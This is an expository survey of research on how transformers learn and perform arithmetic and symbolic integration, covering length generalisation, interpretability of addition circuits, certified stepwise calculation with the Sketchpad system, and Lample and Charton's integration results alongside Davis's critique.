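Writing out intermediate steps overcomes the limit on depth by giving the model more passes through its layers. To multiply 47 × 6, a model can write that 7 × 6 is 42, put down the 2 and carry the 4. The next step only has to work out 4 × 6 + 4 = 28. Each step combines a few digits, however long the factors are, but longer factors need more text. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers this way requires 400 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions.

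Even where suitable weights exist, training has to find them from a limited set of examples, which do not determine the correct outputs for other inputs. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) illustrates this with "quus", a function invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Examples that use only numbers below 57 fit quus and addition equally well, so the model needs an inductive bias towards addition. Most attempts to make transformers handle longer numbers try to supply that bias through the format, the training or the architecture.

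### Reaching longer numbers

The simplest remedy is to write numbers backwards. A model that writes 47 + 86 = 133 from the left has to work out every carry before it writes the first digit. If it starts from the right, it can work column by column and recover each carry from what it has already written. For example, if it wrote 3 for the column 4 + 8, a carry must have come in, so the total was 13 and it carries a 1 to the next column. Reversing the digits helps less with multiplication because carries can be much larger, and the model can't tell from a written 4 whether the column total was 84 or 94. The failed model of Bai and colleagues already used reversed digits, so this remedy was not enough for 4-digit products.

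Writing out the working helps a transformer only if every step is small. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained models with about 10.6 million weights, not counting those for the vocabulary, first on encyclopedia text and then on worked arithmetic. In a small test, the best versions got all 25 additions and all 25 subtractions right, but at most 8% of the multiplications. The model got the separate products right but failed to add them correctly. The working added them all in a single step, which meant four numbers for 84 × 32 (2400, 160, 120 and 8) and nine for a pair of 3-digit factors.

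For division, Kasliwal taught the model easier operations first and switched from a format that relied on guessing large parts of the quotient to ordinary long division, one digit at a time. Accuracy with single-digit divisors rose from 4.0% to 86.7%, but accuracy was 0% on 4-digit numbers, which were one digit longer than those in training.

Models can make mistakes in their steps even when the prompt gives them a correct rule. Barman and colleagues gave models a rule for adding two numbers one digit at a time and asked them to write out the state after each step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of 5-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct 5-digit answers came with a fully correct sequence of steps. In the other 66, the model either reached the right answer some other way or made a mistake in its working that did not affect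 the answer.

Another remedy helps the transformer align digits. To add two numbers, it has to match the hundreds digit of one with the hundreds digit of the other, but its usual position signals are based on places in the whole text. An Abacus-style encoding, named after a method by McLeish and colleagues, marks each digit's place within its own number. The transformer still has to learn how to add each column and carry.

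Barman and colleagues compared this encoding with two other changes. One gives the model each number's digits in separate columns and has it produce the answer starting with the rightmost digit. The other keeps the ordinary text and adds number features, which describe a number's size and its position in cycles of 10, 100 and so on. It also adds training objectives that reward internal vectors from which digit places and carries are easy to read. Each table entry gives the share of 2,000 additions with every digit right.

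| Model | Longest numbers in training | Version | Training lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | Plain text | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | Digits in columns | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Plain text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Plain text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
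| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Abacus-style places | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Marking the places helped most at the longest lengths, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in lining up the digits. The 34.2% comes from one small model and is not the method's upper limit. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that stronger position encodings could do better.

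In their October 2026 experiments, Barman and colleagues also tested whether better internal information about numbers is enough for a model to add longer ones. In the plain Llama model, a linear probe could read the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. With the number features, it succeeded 84.8% of the time. Yet accuracy on numbers 3 or 4 digits longer than those in training rose only from 0% to 0.1%. The probe is a limited measure because the last digit of a sum never depends on a carry, so a model could represent it perfectly and still be unable to add long numbers. The researchers also point out that they did not separate trouble representing long numbers from trouble applying the procedure.

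A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers repeatedly, with more rounds for longer inputs, so it can take more steps without writing any text. The Neural GPU used the same principle. But looping also repeats any mistake in the learned step, and the small transformers that Wei ran in the same loop as the cellular automaton failed on longer numbers.

### What language models do when they add

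Language models that learned arithmetic from broad text may not use the method taught in school. Several studies found that they represent numbers partly through periodic features, which are values that repeat at regular intervals as a number grows. For example, a model can place n on a circle at an angle of 36° × n, so that all numbers with the same last digit share a point. To add 7 and 6, it adds 252° and 216°. The result, 468°, is a full turn plus 108°, which is the point for 3, the last digit of 13. Features with longer periods give the approximate size of the answer, which together with the last digit identifies it as 13.

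*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarises the main findings. Zhou and colleagues found that feed-forward layers mostly use low-frequency waves to estimate size, while attention layers use high-frequency waves to handle remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers along a helix, which combines circular position with steady growth, and build the helix for a + b from those for a and b. The small multiplication model of Bai and colleagues also developed periodic features. It represented the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other.

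A pattern inside a model may have no effect on its answers, so researchers also test such patterns by changing them. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) copied internal values from one problem into another and checked whether the model then gave the first problem's answer. The most clearly periodic directions accounted for 84% of the achievable effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in the newer Gemma 4 12B. In some models, periodic features are therefore only part of the mechanism, and possibly a minor part.

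The Gemma model also appeared to compute both digits of an answer before writing the first. When two answers shared a first digit, changing the values that did not affect that digit redirected the second digit in 77.6% of cases.

Other experiments found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) gave a model the sum 347 + 231 and replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512. The answer changed from 578 to 573, taking only its last digit from the other sum's answer, 773. They found such groups in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, even though Llama 3 reads a number like 347 as a single token.

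The separation was only partial. In Llama 3 8B, these replacements gave exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The main tests also left out sums with carries, in which the digits depend on one another. A smaller experiment with carries pointed to the same mechanisms.

Nikankin and colleagues described the process as a "bag of heuristics". According to Baeumel and colleagues' summary of that work, a sparse set of neurons responds to simple patterns in the inputs or the result, with no coherent algorithm. For instance, one neuron might respond to results between 150 and 180, and another to results that end in 3. Each pattern supports many answers, and the correct one gets the most support overall.

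These accounts are largely compatible. Periodic features describe how a model stores numbers, digit circuits describe which neurons produce each digit, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons respond to. Many simple detectors could together produce an answer digit by digit. Researchers disagree more about whether that amounts to a structured procedure. The circuit experiments used numbers of at most 3 digits, so they cannot show whether the same mechanism would handle carries in numbers of any length.

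Errors on longer numbers suggest that ordinary transformers often don't learn to add. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake explained 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5.

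In one kind of error, the model shifted one number sideways before adding. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted it by three places, which suggests a link to tokens that hold several digits. In the other kind, the model carried when a column summed to 9 or failed to carry when it summed to 10. These carry errors occurred largely independently, so each extra borderline column lowers the chance of a correct sum by about the same factor. They occur at the carry boundaries where Yuan and colleagues expected transformers to fail.

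Multiplication errors look different. Bolton and colleagues tested small models on 16,991 multiplication problems with numbers of up to 4 digits, without letting them write out steps. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Most errors in the two leading digits were off by one.

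One would expect this from a model that tracks size and parity better than exact digits, and parity is a periodic feature with a period of 2. But the researchers did not look inside the model to confirm the link. The parity pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models they tested.

### From Marcus's verdict to the models of late 2026

In 2023, multiplication was a standard example of what language models could not do. Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, argued that no amount of data would teach them to do it reliably. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, recalls that he and Steven Pinker made nearly the same argument about English past tenses in the early 1990s. They argued that children learn irregular verbs by similarity to examples but regular verbs in a more abstract way, and that the neural networks of the time could not learn in that more abstract way.

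Marcus's evidence came from MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic records with worked steps. It got 85.16% of 5-digit multiplications right, compared with ChatGPT's 5.43%, but its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew. A pocket calculator scores 100% at every length because it contains the multiplication algorithm. Marcus concluded that the model had never learned that algorithm, that pure language models were stuck, and that some kind of hybrid might work.

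This was a fair description of the models of 2023, but it was wrong about how accurate models could become. *LLM Mental Math* (2025) is an informal test of seven fixed products, with five attempts at each. In May 2025, no model solved the hardest one, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, but in a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 attempts right. The test is small, its hardest problem has such a regular pattern that the answer may appear in training text, and the page does not state whether the models could use tools or reason in writing. In a larger comparison in *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also got every product of up to 20 digits right, and erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

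A model's size and its ability to write out intermediate steps both appear to matter. The models in Mohsenvand's comparison could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, more than enough for the 400 single-digit products needed to multiply two 20-digit numbers. Small models that must answer immediately are still unreliable. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the most accurate of the five that Bolton and colleagues tested, solved only 60.8% of much shorter multiplication problems correctly.

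Training on worked steps did not teach MathGLM a method that worked on longer numbers, but the newer models evidently have one that works to at least 20 digits. Their developers do not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models learned long multiplication from ordinary text or from many worked examples made to teach it.

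## Can a network's arithmetic be guaranteed for numbers it was never tested on?

GPT-6.1 Sol was tested on only 20 products in 20-digit multiplication. It got them all right, but no sample can guarantee that it would get the rest right. A guarantee has to be based on how the system calculates.

### How errors escape testing

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, ask how many examples it takes to rule out every faulty network of a given kind. They start with a correct circuit of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. One extra gate can detect a particular pattern in the input and force a wrong output whenever it appears, while leaving the circuit correct on all other inputs.

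Each pattern gives a different faulty circuit, and one example can expose only one of them. There are 2ᵗ patterns of t bits, so a tester who cannot rule out the extra gate needs at least 2ᵗ examples. The pattern can cover the whole input, so two 32-bit numbers require 2⁶⁴ examples, one for every possible pair. The same bound holds for a simplified transformer with one extra attention head and six extra values in each vector.

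These are worst cases that ordinary training might never produce, so the researchers also trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions, with supervision of the intermediate steps. They selected models that had made no errors in extensive checks. On a large new test set, some of these models still made mistakes, often on different inputs from one another.

The bound assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. If a system is known to split every sum into steps, and each step is one of a few hundred possible cases, testing those cases is enough.

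### A learned program with a proof

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) used this idea to prove that a trained network adds correctly at every length. Their network was a Neural Programmer-Interpreter, an existing design in which a recurrent network acts as a controller. For addition, a grid holds the two numbers, the carries and the answer. The controller reads the cells under four pointers and chooses the next action, such as writing a digit or moving the pointers left.

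In the original version, one call to the addition program loops through all the columns, and the controller's hidden state (its internal memory) carries over from each column to the next. By the 4,000th column, the hidden state could hold values that never occur in shorter sums, so tests on short sums cannot show how the controller will behave there.

Cai and colleagues changed the training examples so that the program adds one column and then calls itself to add the rest. The hidden state resets to zero at every call, so only the carry on the grid passes to the next column. Each call takes a fixed number of steps and handles one of a finite set of combinations of digits and carry. The researchers listed these combinations, ran the trained controller on problems that produce all of them, and found that every action matched that of a correct program.

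Both versions added correctly at every length tested, up to 5,000 digits, but they differed at sorting. After training on lists of two numbers, the original version sorted 6.7% of three-number lists and no eight-number lists, while the fully recursive version sorted every list tested, including those with 90 numbers.

The controller also passed checks on cases missing from its training data, which is evidence of real generalisation. But the designers supplied the procedure, because the 200 traces it learned from spelled out each action, including when the program should call itself. Papazov and colleagues' differentiable transducer also learned from traces, but its internal state persists from step to step, and the evidence that it works comes from tests.

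Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, applied the idea to pretrained language models. According to Mohsenvand, they limited each step to reading a fixed prompt and a pair of neighbouring symbols, then checked a model on all 1,857 rules of a system that can carry out any computation. They also proved that a language model with random weights can perform universal computation. The capability therefore comes from feeding outputs back in as inputs, and does not depend on anything the model learned.

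### How Sketchpad adds

Sketchpad (Mohsenvand, October 2026) applies the same principle to school arithmetic. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that reads both images and text, with an adapter of 10.2 million added weights. The numbers are written on a sheet, a grid with at most one digit per cell. An ordinary program, the runtime, gives the model a picture of three cells and a token that names the operation. For addition, the cells hold the carry and the two digits of one column.

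The model answers with the column total, from 0 to 19, or with H for halt. The runtime writes down the last digit, puts any carry above the next column, and moves the view one column to the left. Nothing else passes between steps. Adding 347 and 286 takes four of them:

| Step | Carry | Top digit | Bottom digit | Model's output | Runtime writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | 7 | 6 | 13 | 3, carry 1 |
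| 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 3, carry 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | blank | blank | blank | H | nothing |

Adding two 1,000-digit numbers takes about 1,000 steps, but they are the same kinds of step used to add shorter numbers. The carry cell has two possible contents and each of the two digit cells has 11, so there are only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible combinations at any step.

Multiplication works the same way, except that the model also outputs the next operation. Given 7 and 6 with no carry, it outputs the digit 2, the carry 4 and an instruction to add the 2 to the running total. Multiplication has 1,553 views. Another 651, for subtraction and estimating the digits of a quotient, bring the overall total to 2,446. These views also let the system divide and find square roots and greatest common divisors.

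Mohsenvand checks every view with a margin test. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score and outputs the token with the highest one. The margin is the correct token's score minus the best score of any other token:

m = z(correct) − max z(other)

A view passes if the smallest margin among its outputs is above zero. All 2,446 views passed on a laptop's graphics processor. The smallest margin in any view was 3.02, for 5 + 6 with no incoming carry.

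The size of the margin matters because the scores shift slightly with the hardware and with how many views the model processes at once. If no score moves by more than τ, a margin above 2τ keeps the correct token ranked first, so a margin of 3.02 allows shifts of just under 1.51. The largest shift Mohsenvand found when grouping views was 1.09. Compression can change the margins much more. Storing a preliminary version's weights in 4 bits moved some margins from +9.4 to −8.9, turning right answers into wrong ones. The check therefore has to run on the device and files in use, where it takes 3.5 minutes.

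### What the theorems establish

Let c be the state of the whole calculation, including the sheet and the position of the view. If f is the model, each step is

cₜ₊₁ = paint(cₜ, f(view(cₜ)))

where "view" picks out the three cells and "paint" writes the model's output. A reference run does the same with a table T of correct outputs in place of f. The first theorem states that if f and T agree on every view that the reference runs reach, the model's run is identical to the reference run at every step, whatever the length. The proof is by induction. If the two sheets are the same at step t, the model sees the correct view and gives the correct output, so the sheets are also the same at step t + 1. The converse holds too, provided that different outputs always leave different sheets.

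Mohsenvand proved the theorem in Lean. The proof assumes that the runtime shows only views in the table and that its procedures for adding, multiplying and so on are correct. The procedures are classical, and the runtime checks at every step that the view is in the table.

The companion theorem covers models whose steps also read earlier steps, as they do in chain of thought. For any finite set of tests, some model passes them all and still fails on a longer run. The proof constructs one from a correct lookup and a single attention head. The lookup gives the correct answer a lead of R, and the head adds

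η = 4Rk / (eᶜ + n)

to the score of a wrong answer. Here n is the number of tokens after the first, k is how many of those are inputs to the calculation, and c is a constant that the constructor chooses. Roughly half of the tokens are inputs, so η climbs towards 2R as the text grows, and the wrong answer wins once η passes R. A large c delays this. If the longest test has 1,000 tokens, setting eᶜ to 3,005 makes the model answer correctly for 1,501 steps and fail on the next one.

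This limits what testing can establish, but it does not mean that models using chain of thought fail this way. A proof could also use the model's weights. Mohsenvand shows that such a model stays exact if earlier text never moves any score by more than τ and every margin exceeds 2τ. Proving that bound for a large language model would probably be hard.

### Sketchpad against ten language models

Mohsenvand chose 220 problems in advance, with 20 at each length. The sums had numbers of 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 digits, and the products had factors of 2 to 20 digits. The table gives the number of exact answers.

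| System | Sums, 10–100 digits (of 60) | Sums, 300 digits (of 20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products (of 120) | All (of 220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 60 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 54 | 7 | 0 | 107 | 168 |
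| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 0 | 93 | 156 |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 | 4 | 0 | 98 | 152 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 82 | 121 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no written reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |

Each language model had one attempt per problem. Each could use up to 32,768 output tokens, including reasoning, except the smallest, which did better without written reasoning. The three frontier models ran at a high reasoning setting. Mohsenvand's methods section mentions no calculator or code tool for any of them.

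A difference of three or four problems could be chance, so the scores alone do not show that Sketchpad is more reliable than GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. The certificate does show this for problems already on the sheet. The seven errors by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were hard to spot because each was a complete answer, well within the token limit. These answers had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. By contrast, nine of Gemini's 13 errors were replies that ran out of tokens, as were most errors by the other models except Gemma.

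### What the guarantee leaves out

The trained model supplies very little of the procedure. Ordinary code lays out the problem, moves the view and, in division, runs the outer loop. Training used the same 2,446 views as the final check. This is legitimate because no other views can occur, but it means the adapter memorised a table of cases and did not have to generalise. Without the adapter, the model passed only 12 views, all of which copy a digit. A 242-row lookup table inside the runtime would add equally well and much faster. Each model step takes about 0.1 seconds on a laptop, so one 1,000-digit sum takes well over a minute.

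The guarantee also applies only when the right problem is on the sheet. Mohsenvand trained a dialogue version that decides when to use the sheet and writes the calculation itself, and it set up about 7% of new word problems incorrectly. On 1,069 new grade-school problems, it scored 49.1%, compared with 54.9% for the original model. Its accuracy was lower both when it used the sheet and when it answered directly, so Mohsenvand attributes the loss to weaker reasoning over several steps.

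### Writing the program into the weights

A designer can also skip training and calculate weights that make a transformer run a chosen program. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) does this with a looped transformer, whose input holds both the instructions and the memory. The construction takes ten layers to run a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or negative. That instruction can express any computation if it is repeated often enough.

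*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) fits 22 instructions into eight layers and executes one instruction per pass. A compiler translates programs written in a subset of C, including a Sudoku solver, into these instructions. All 22 share one subtraction layer, which relies on ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For any integer t, ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is exactly 1 if t is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, so a few such pairs can test which range a number falls in.

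To find the bit of a − b with place value P, the layer takes that bit and all the bits to its right in each number, then subtracts b's part from a's to get D. The bit is 1 if D is from −P to −1 or from P to 2P − 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, 5 − 3 is 101 − 011 in binary. For the twos bit, D is 1 − 3 = −2, so the bit is 1. D is 0 for the ones bit and 2 for the fours bit, so both bits are 0. The result is 010, which is 2.

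Turkcan proves that the rule works for numbers of any fixed width and checks all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. The proof assumes that the stored bits are exact, so other parts of the network round them back to −1 or +1, the values that represent 0 and 1.

Loom can only run programs, but the newest work puts exact circuits inside models that can also hold a conversation. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) widens the vectors of two pretrained models and uses the added space for a circuit that adds, subtracts and multiplies. These models rescale each vector by a factor the designer cannot know in advance, so Sah stores a constant beside each value and uses the ratio of the two, which rescaling does not change.

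On 1,200 six-digit problems, the circuit running in 16-bit arithmetic was right 99.17% of the time in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and 100% of the time in Qwen 3.5 4B. In 32-bit arithmetic, it was right 100% of the time in both. Sah's error bounds guarantee correct carries for values up to 81 (9 × 9) in 32-bit arithmetic, but only up to 28 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the 16-bit scores are only test results. Each circuit also has a fixed size, between 4 and 8 digits, and cannot divide.

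A whole processor isn't limited to the fixed list of operations, but it takes many more steps. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes Qwenputer, a 32-bit processor compiled into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, and an extended version called QwenPU. When QwenPU ran a tiny story-writing model as a program, the host model used about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story.

### Representing a procedure and learning it

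AdderBoard is a contest, maintained by Papailiopoulos, for the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers. It lists trained and hand-coded models separately because hand-coded weights show what a transformer can represent, but not what training would find. An AI agent described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) designed a five-parameter entry in eight minutes, and the entry passed all 10,010 test additions. Those tests cover a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²⁰ possible pairs, but proving that a model adds every pair correctly should be far easier with five parameters than with billions.

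In Sah's experiments, the same two models solved six-digit problems almost perfectly with the written circuits, but scored 42.2% and 61.7% after fine-tuning on 12,800 examples. The fine-tuning lasted only 400 steps, so longer training might have raised the scores. The written circuits show that both models can hold a working circuit, so inability to hold one doesn't explain the low scores.

Chawla and Dhiman combined the two approaches. They trained a small story-writing network whose calculations were restricted to whole numbers from −256 to 256, all of which the host model's 16-bit format can represent exactly. They then compiled the trained network into the host, where it needed one token per character. Compilation preserved what the network had learned, including its mistakes, and the compiled network matched a separate whole-number version in every tested run. It predicted text less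 well than the model that QwenPU ran, at 1.145 bits per character against 0.894 (lower is better).

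## Can a transformer integrate functions by itself?

Long addition can be reduced to a few hundred cases, which a designer can write into a network's weights or check one by one after training. Integration, which means finding a function whose derivative is a given function, has no such short list. Differentiation is easy because a handful of fixed rules covers every formula. For example, they turn x sin x + cos x into x cos x. Recovering the original function from x cos x takes a search, because the formula doesn't show which technique to try, and the terms sin x and −sin x, which cancelled during differentiation, no longer appear in it.

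An elementary function combines arithmetic with roots, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and their inverses. Some elementary functions, such as e^(x²), have integrals that cannot be written this way. Modern algebra programs build on a method that Robert Risch published in 1970. Lample and Charton (2019) point out in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* that a complete description of the method takes more than 100 pages and that current programs do not implement all of it.

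An integral is much easier to check than to find. A program can differentiate a network's guess and test whether the result equals the original function. This test can fail because, as Davis (2019) notes in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, no procedure can decide for every elementary formula whether it simplifies to zero, though programs can often do so in practice.

### Integration as translation

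Lample and Charton trained a standard transformer to translate a function into its integral. They treated each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and numbers or variables at the ends. They then wrote the tree in prefix order, which puts each operator before the things it applies to, so 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) becomes "+ 2 × 3 + 5 2" and needs no brackets. The model had six layers and eight attention heads, and larger versions did no better.

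Training required tens of millions of solved problems, which the researchers generated in three ways. In the forward method, SymPy, a free algebra program, tries to integrate random functions, and the generator keeps the ones it solves. The backward method starts from a random answer and differentiates it. Suppose the answer is x sin(eˣ). The product rule gives sin(eˣ) plus x times the derivative of sin(eˣ), which is eˣ cos(eˣ). The training pair is then:

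| | Formula | Prefix sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | sin(eˣ) + x eˣ cos(eˣ) | + sin exp x × x × exp x cos exp x |
| Answer | x sin(eˣ) | × x sin exp x |

The third method uses integration by parts. For two random functions F and G with derivatives f and g,

∫Fg = FG − ∫fG

If the data already contain the integral of fG, integration by parts gives the integral of Fg, where f and g are the derivatives of F and G. For example, if F = x and G = sin x, then fG is sin x, whose integral is −cos x. The integral of x cos x is therefore x sin x + cos x.

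The three methods produce problems and answers of different lengths. Forward problems average 19 tokens, and their answers average 50. Backward problems are longer than their answers, averaging 70 tokens against 21. Integration by parts keeps both short, with averages of 18 tokens for problems and 26 for answers. The researchers generated 20 million forward pairs, 40 million backward pairs and 20 million by parts, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10³⁴ expressions possible with the operators, functions and numbers they used.

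To answer a problem, the model uses beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers at once. A beam of 50 produces 50 candidates, which SymPy then checks. The problem counts as solved if any candidate is right.

### Scores against algebra programs

Lample and Charton also trained models on differential equations, which relate an unknown function to its derivatives. They made these problems backwards too, starting from a solution and deriving an equation for it. The table gives accuracy on 5,000 new problems of each kind.

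| Candidates checked | Forward integrals | Backward integrals | Integrals by parts | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 77.6% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 95.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 90.5% | 73.0% |
| 50 | 96.2% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 94.0% | 81.2% |

They then compared the model with three commercial programs on 500 problems of each type, using backward problems for the integrals.

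| System | Integrals | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica, 30-second limit | 84.0% | 77.2% | 61.6% |
| Maple | 67.4% | – | – |
| Matlab | 65.2% | – | – |
| Transformer, 1 candidate | 98.4% | 81.2% | 40.8% |
| Transformer, 10 candidates | 99.6% | 94.0% | 73.2% |
| Transformer, 50 candidates | 99.6% | 97.0% | 81.0% |

The time limit does not explain the gap between Mathematica and the transformer on integrals. With three minutes per problem, Mathematica solved 84.6% and timed out on 1.6%, so more time could have raised its score to at most 86.2%. The transformer typically answered in less than a second.

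One problem that Mathematica and Matlab both failed was

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(1 − 16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴)

The transformer found the integral, sin⁻¹(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). Mathematica solved the problem only after the researchers rewrote the expression under the root as 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)², a step the transformer did not need.

### Training on one kind of problem and testing on another

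The scores fell sharply when the training and test problems came from different generators. These are the results with 50 candidates:

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Lample and Charton attribute the failure to the training data. A model trained only on backward pairs learns that integration shortens formulas, which is wrong for forward problems, and it fails on functions as simple as x⁵ sin x. Adding the missing kinds of problem to the training data restores the score.

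That remedy works for the three test sets, but the explanation implies that the model had learned a pattern in the generator's output along with whatever it had learned about integration, since the rules of calculus hold for answers of any length. Still, the model did more than imitate SymPy. SymPy solved only 30% of the backward test problems, and the model trained on SymPy's solutions sometimes succeeded where SymPy failed. For instance, it correctly integrated x²(tan² x + 1) + 2x tan x + 1 to get x² tan x + x.

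### What the comparison left out

Davis called the result impressive but the claim to outperform Mathematica "very much overstated". His main complaint was about the test problems. Lample and Charton left forward problems out of the comparison because an algebra program had already solved them all. But backward problems are also unusual, since their very long integrands happen to have much shorter elementary integrals, and makers of algebra programs had little reason to prioritize them. The by-parts problems might have been more neutral, but the paper gives no comparison on them.

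Mathematica's score depends heavily on the test set. In *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues (2021) built a test set of 2,425 functions by multiplying elementary functions, and Mathematica integrated 98.30% of them.

The scoring also favoured the transformer, because algebra programs can answer with special functions (named functions that aren't elementary), and Lample and Charton counted such answers as failures. Davis thinks this matters little for integrals but a great deal for differential equations, where Mathematica was searching a far larger space of possible solutions. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025), a later paper on choosing among Maple's integration methods, extends the generators to special functions.

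The model also covered only functions of one variable, always called x, with no letters standing for constants. Davis was almost certain that it could not integrate 1/(x² + a²), a standard exercise for calculus students. He also suspected that it might rely on the fixed order in which a program writes the factors of a derivative, but he did not test this.

Another gap is simplification. The function sin²(e^(eˣ)) + cos²(e^(eˣ)) looks complicated but always equals 1, so its integral is x. The backward and by-parts methods cannot produce such a problem, and the forward method almost never would. Charton told Davis that the system did not simplify its input and could not have solved problems of this kind. Davis thought this would be easy to fix, either by simplifying the input first or by training on deliberately complicated versions of simple functions. The first fix would leave more of the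 work to a symbolic engine.

Finally, the transformer always gives an answer. A slightly altered backward problem almost certainly has no elementary integral, but the model still outputs a formula. Mathematica would normally give up or run out of time. Davis argues that Mathematica would easily win on random complicated functions if a wrong answer counted as worse than none. Checking every candidate removes most of this disadvantage, because the system can reject wrong answers and return none.

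### How new were the test problems?

Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, looked for overlap between the training and test data. They replaced every number with the same placeholder, turned every minus sign into a plus, and counted the test expressions that then matched a training expression. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, summarise the overlap as up to 74%. The original counts give a maximum slightly above 74%, and the overlap varies widely between generators.

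| Generator | Test expressions | Matched in training | Accuracy, 1 candidate | Lowest possible accuracy on unmatched expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 9,319 | 25% | 98.4% | about 98% |
| Forward | 9,986 | 65% | 93.6% | about 82% |
| By parts | 7,777 | 76% | 96.8% | about 87% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the model solved every matched problem and that Lample and Charton's 5,000 test problems overlapped with the training data to the same extent. Even then, the model must have solved most of the unmatched problems. Near-copies therefore cannot account for the high scores, least of all on the backward problems used in the comparison with Mathematica.

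A match also doesn't always make a problem easy. Under this test, 1/(x² + 1) and 1/(x² − 1) count as the same expression, but the integral of the first is an inverse tangent, while the integral of the second involves logarithms.

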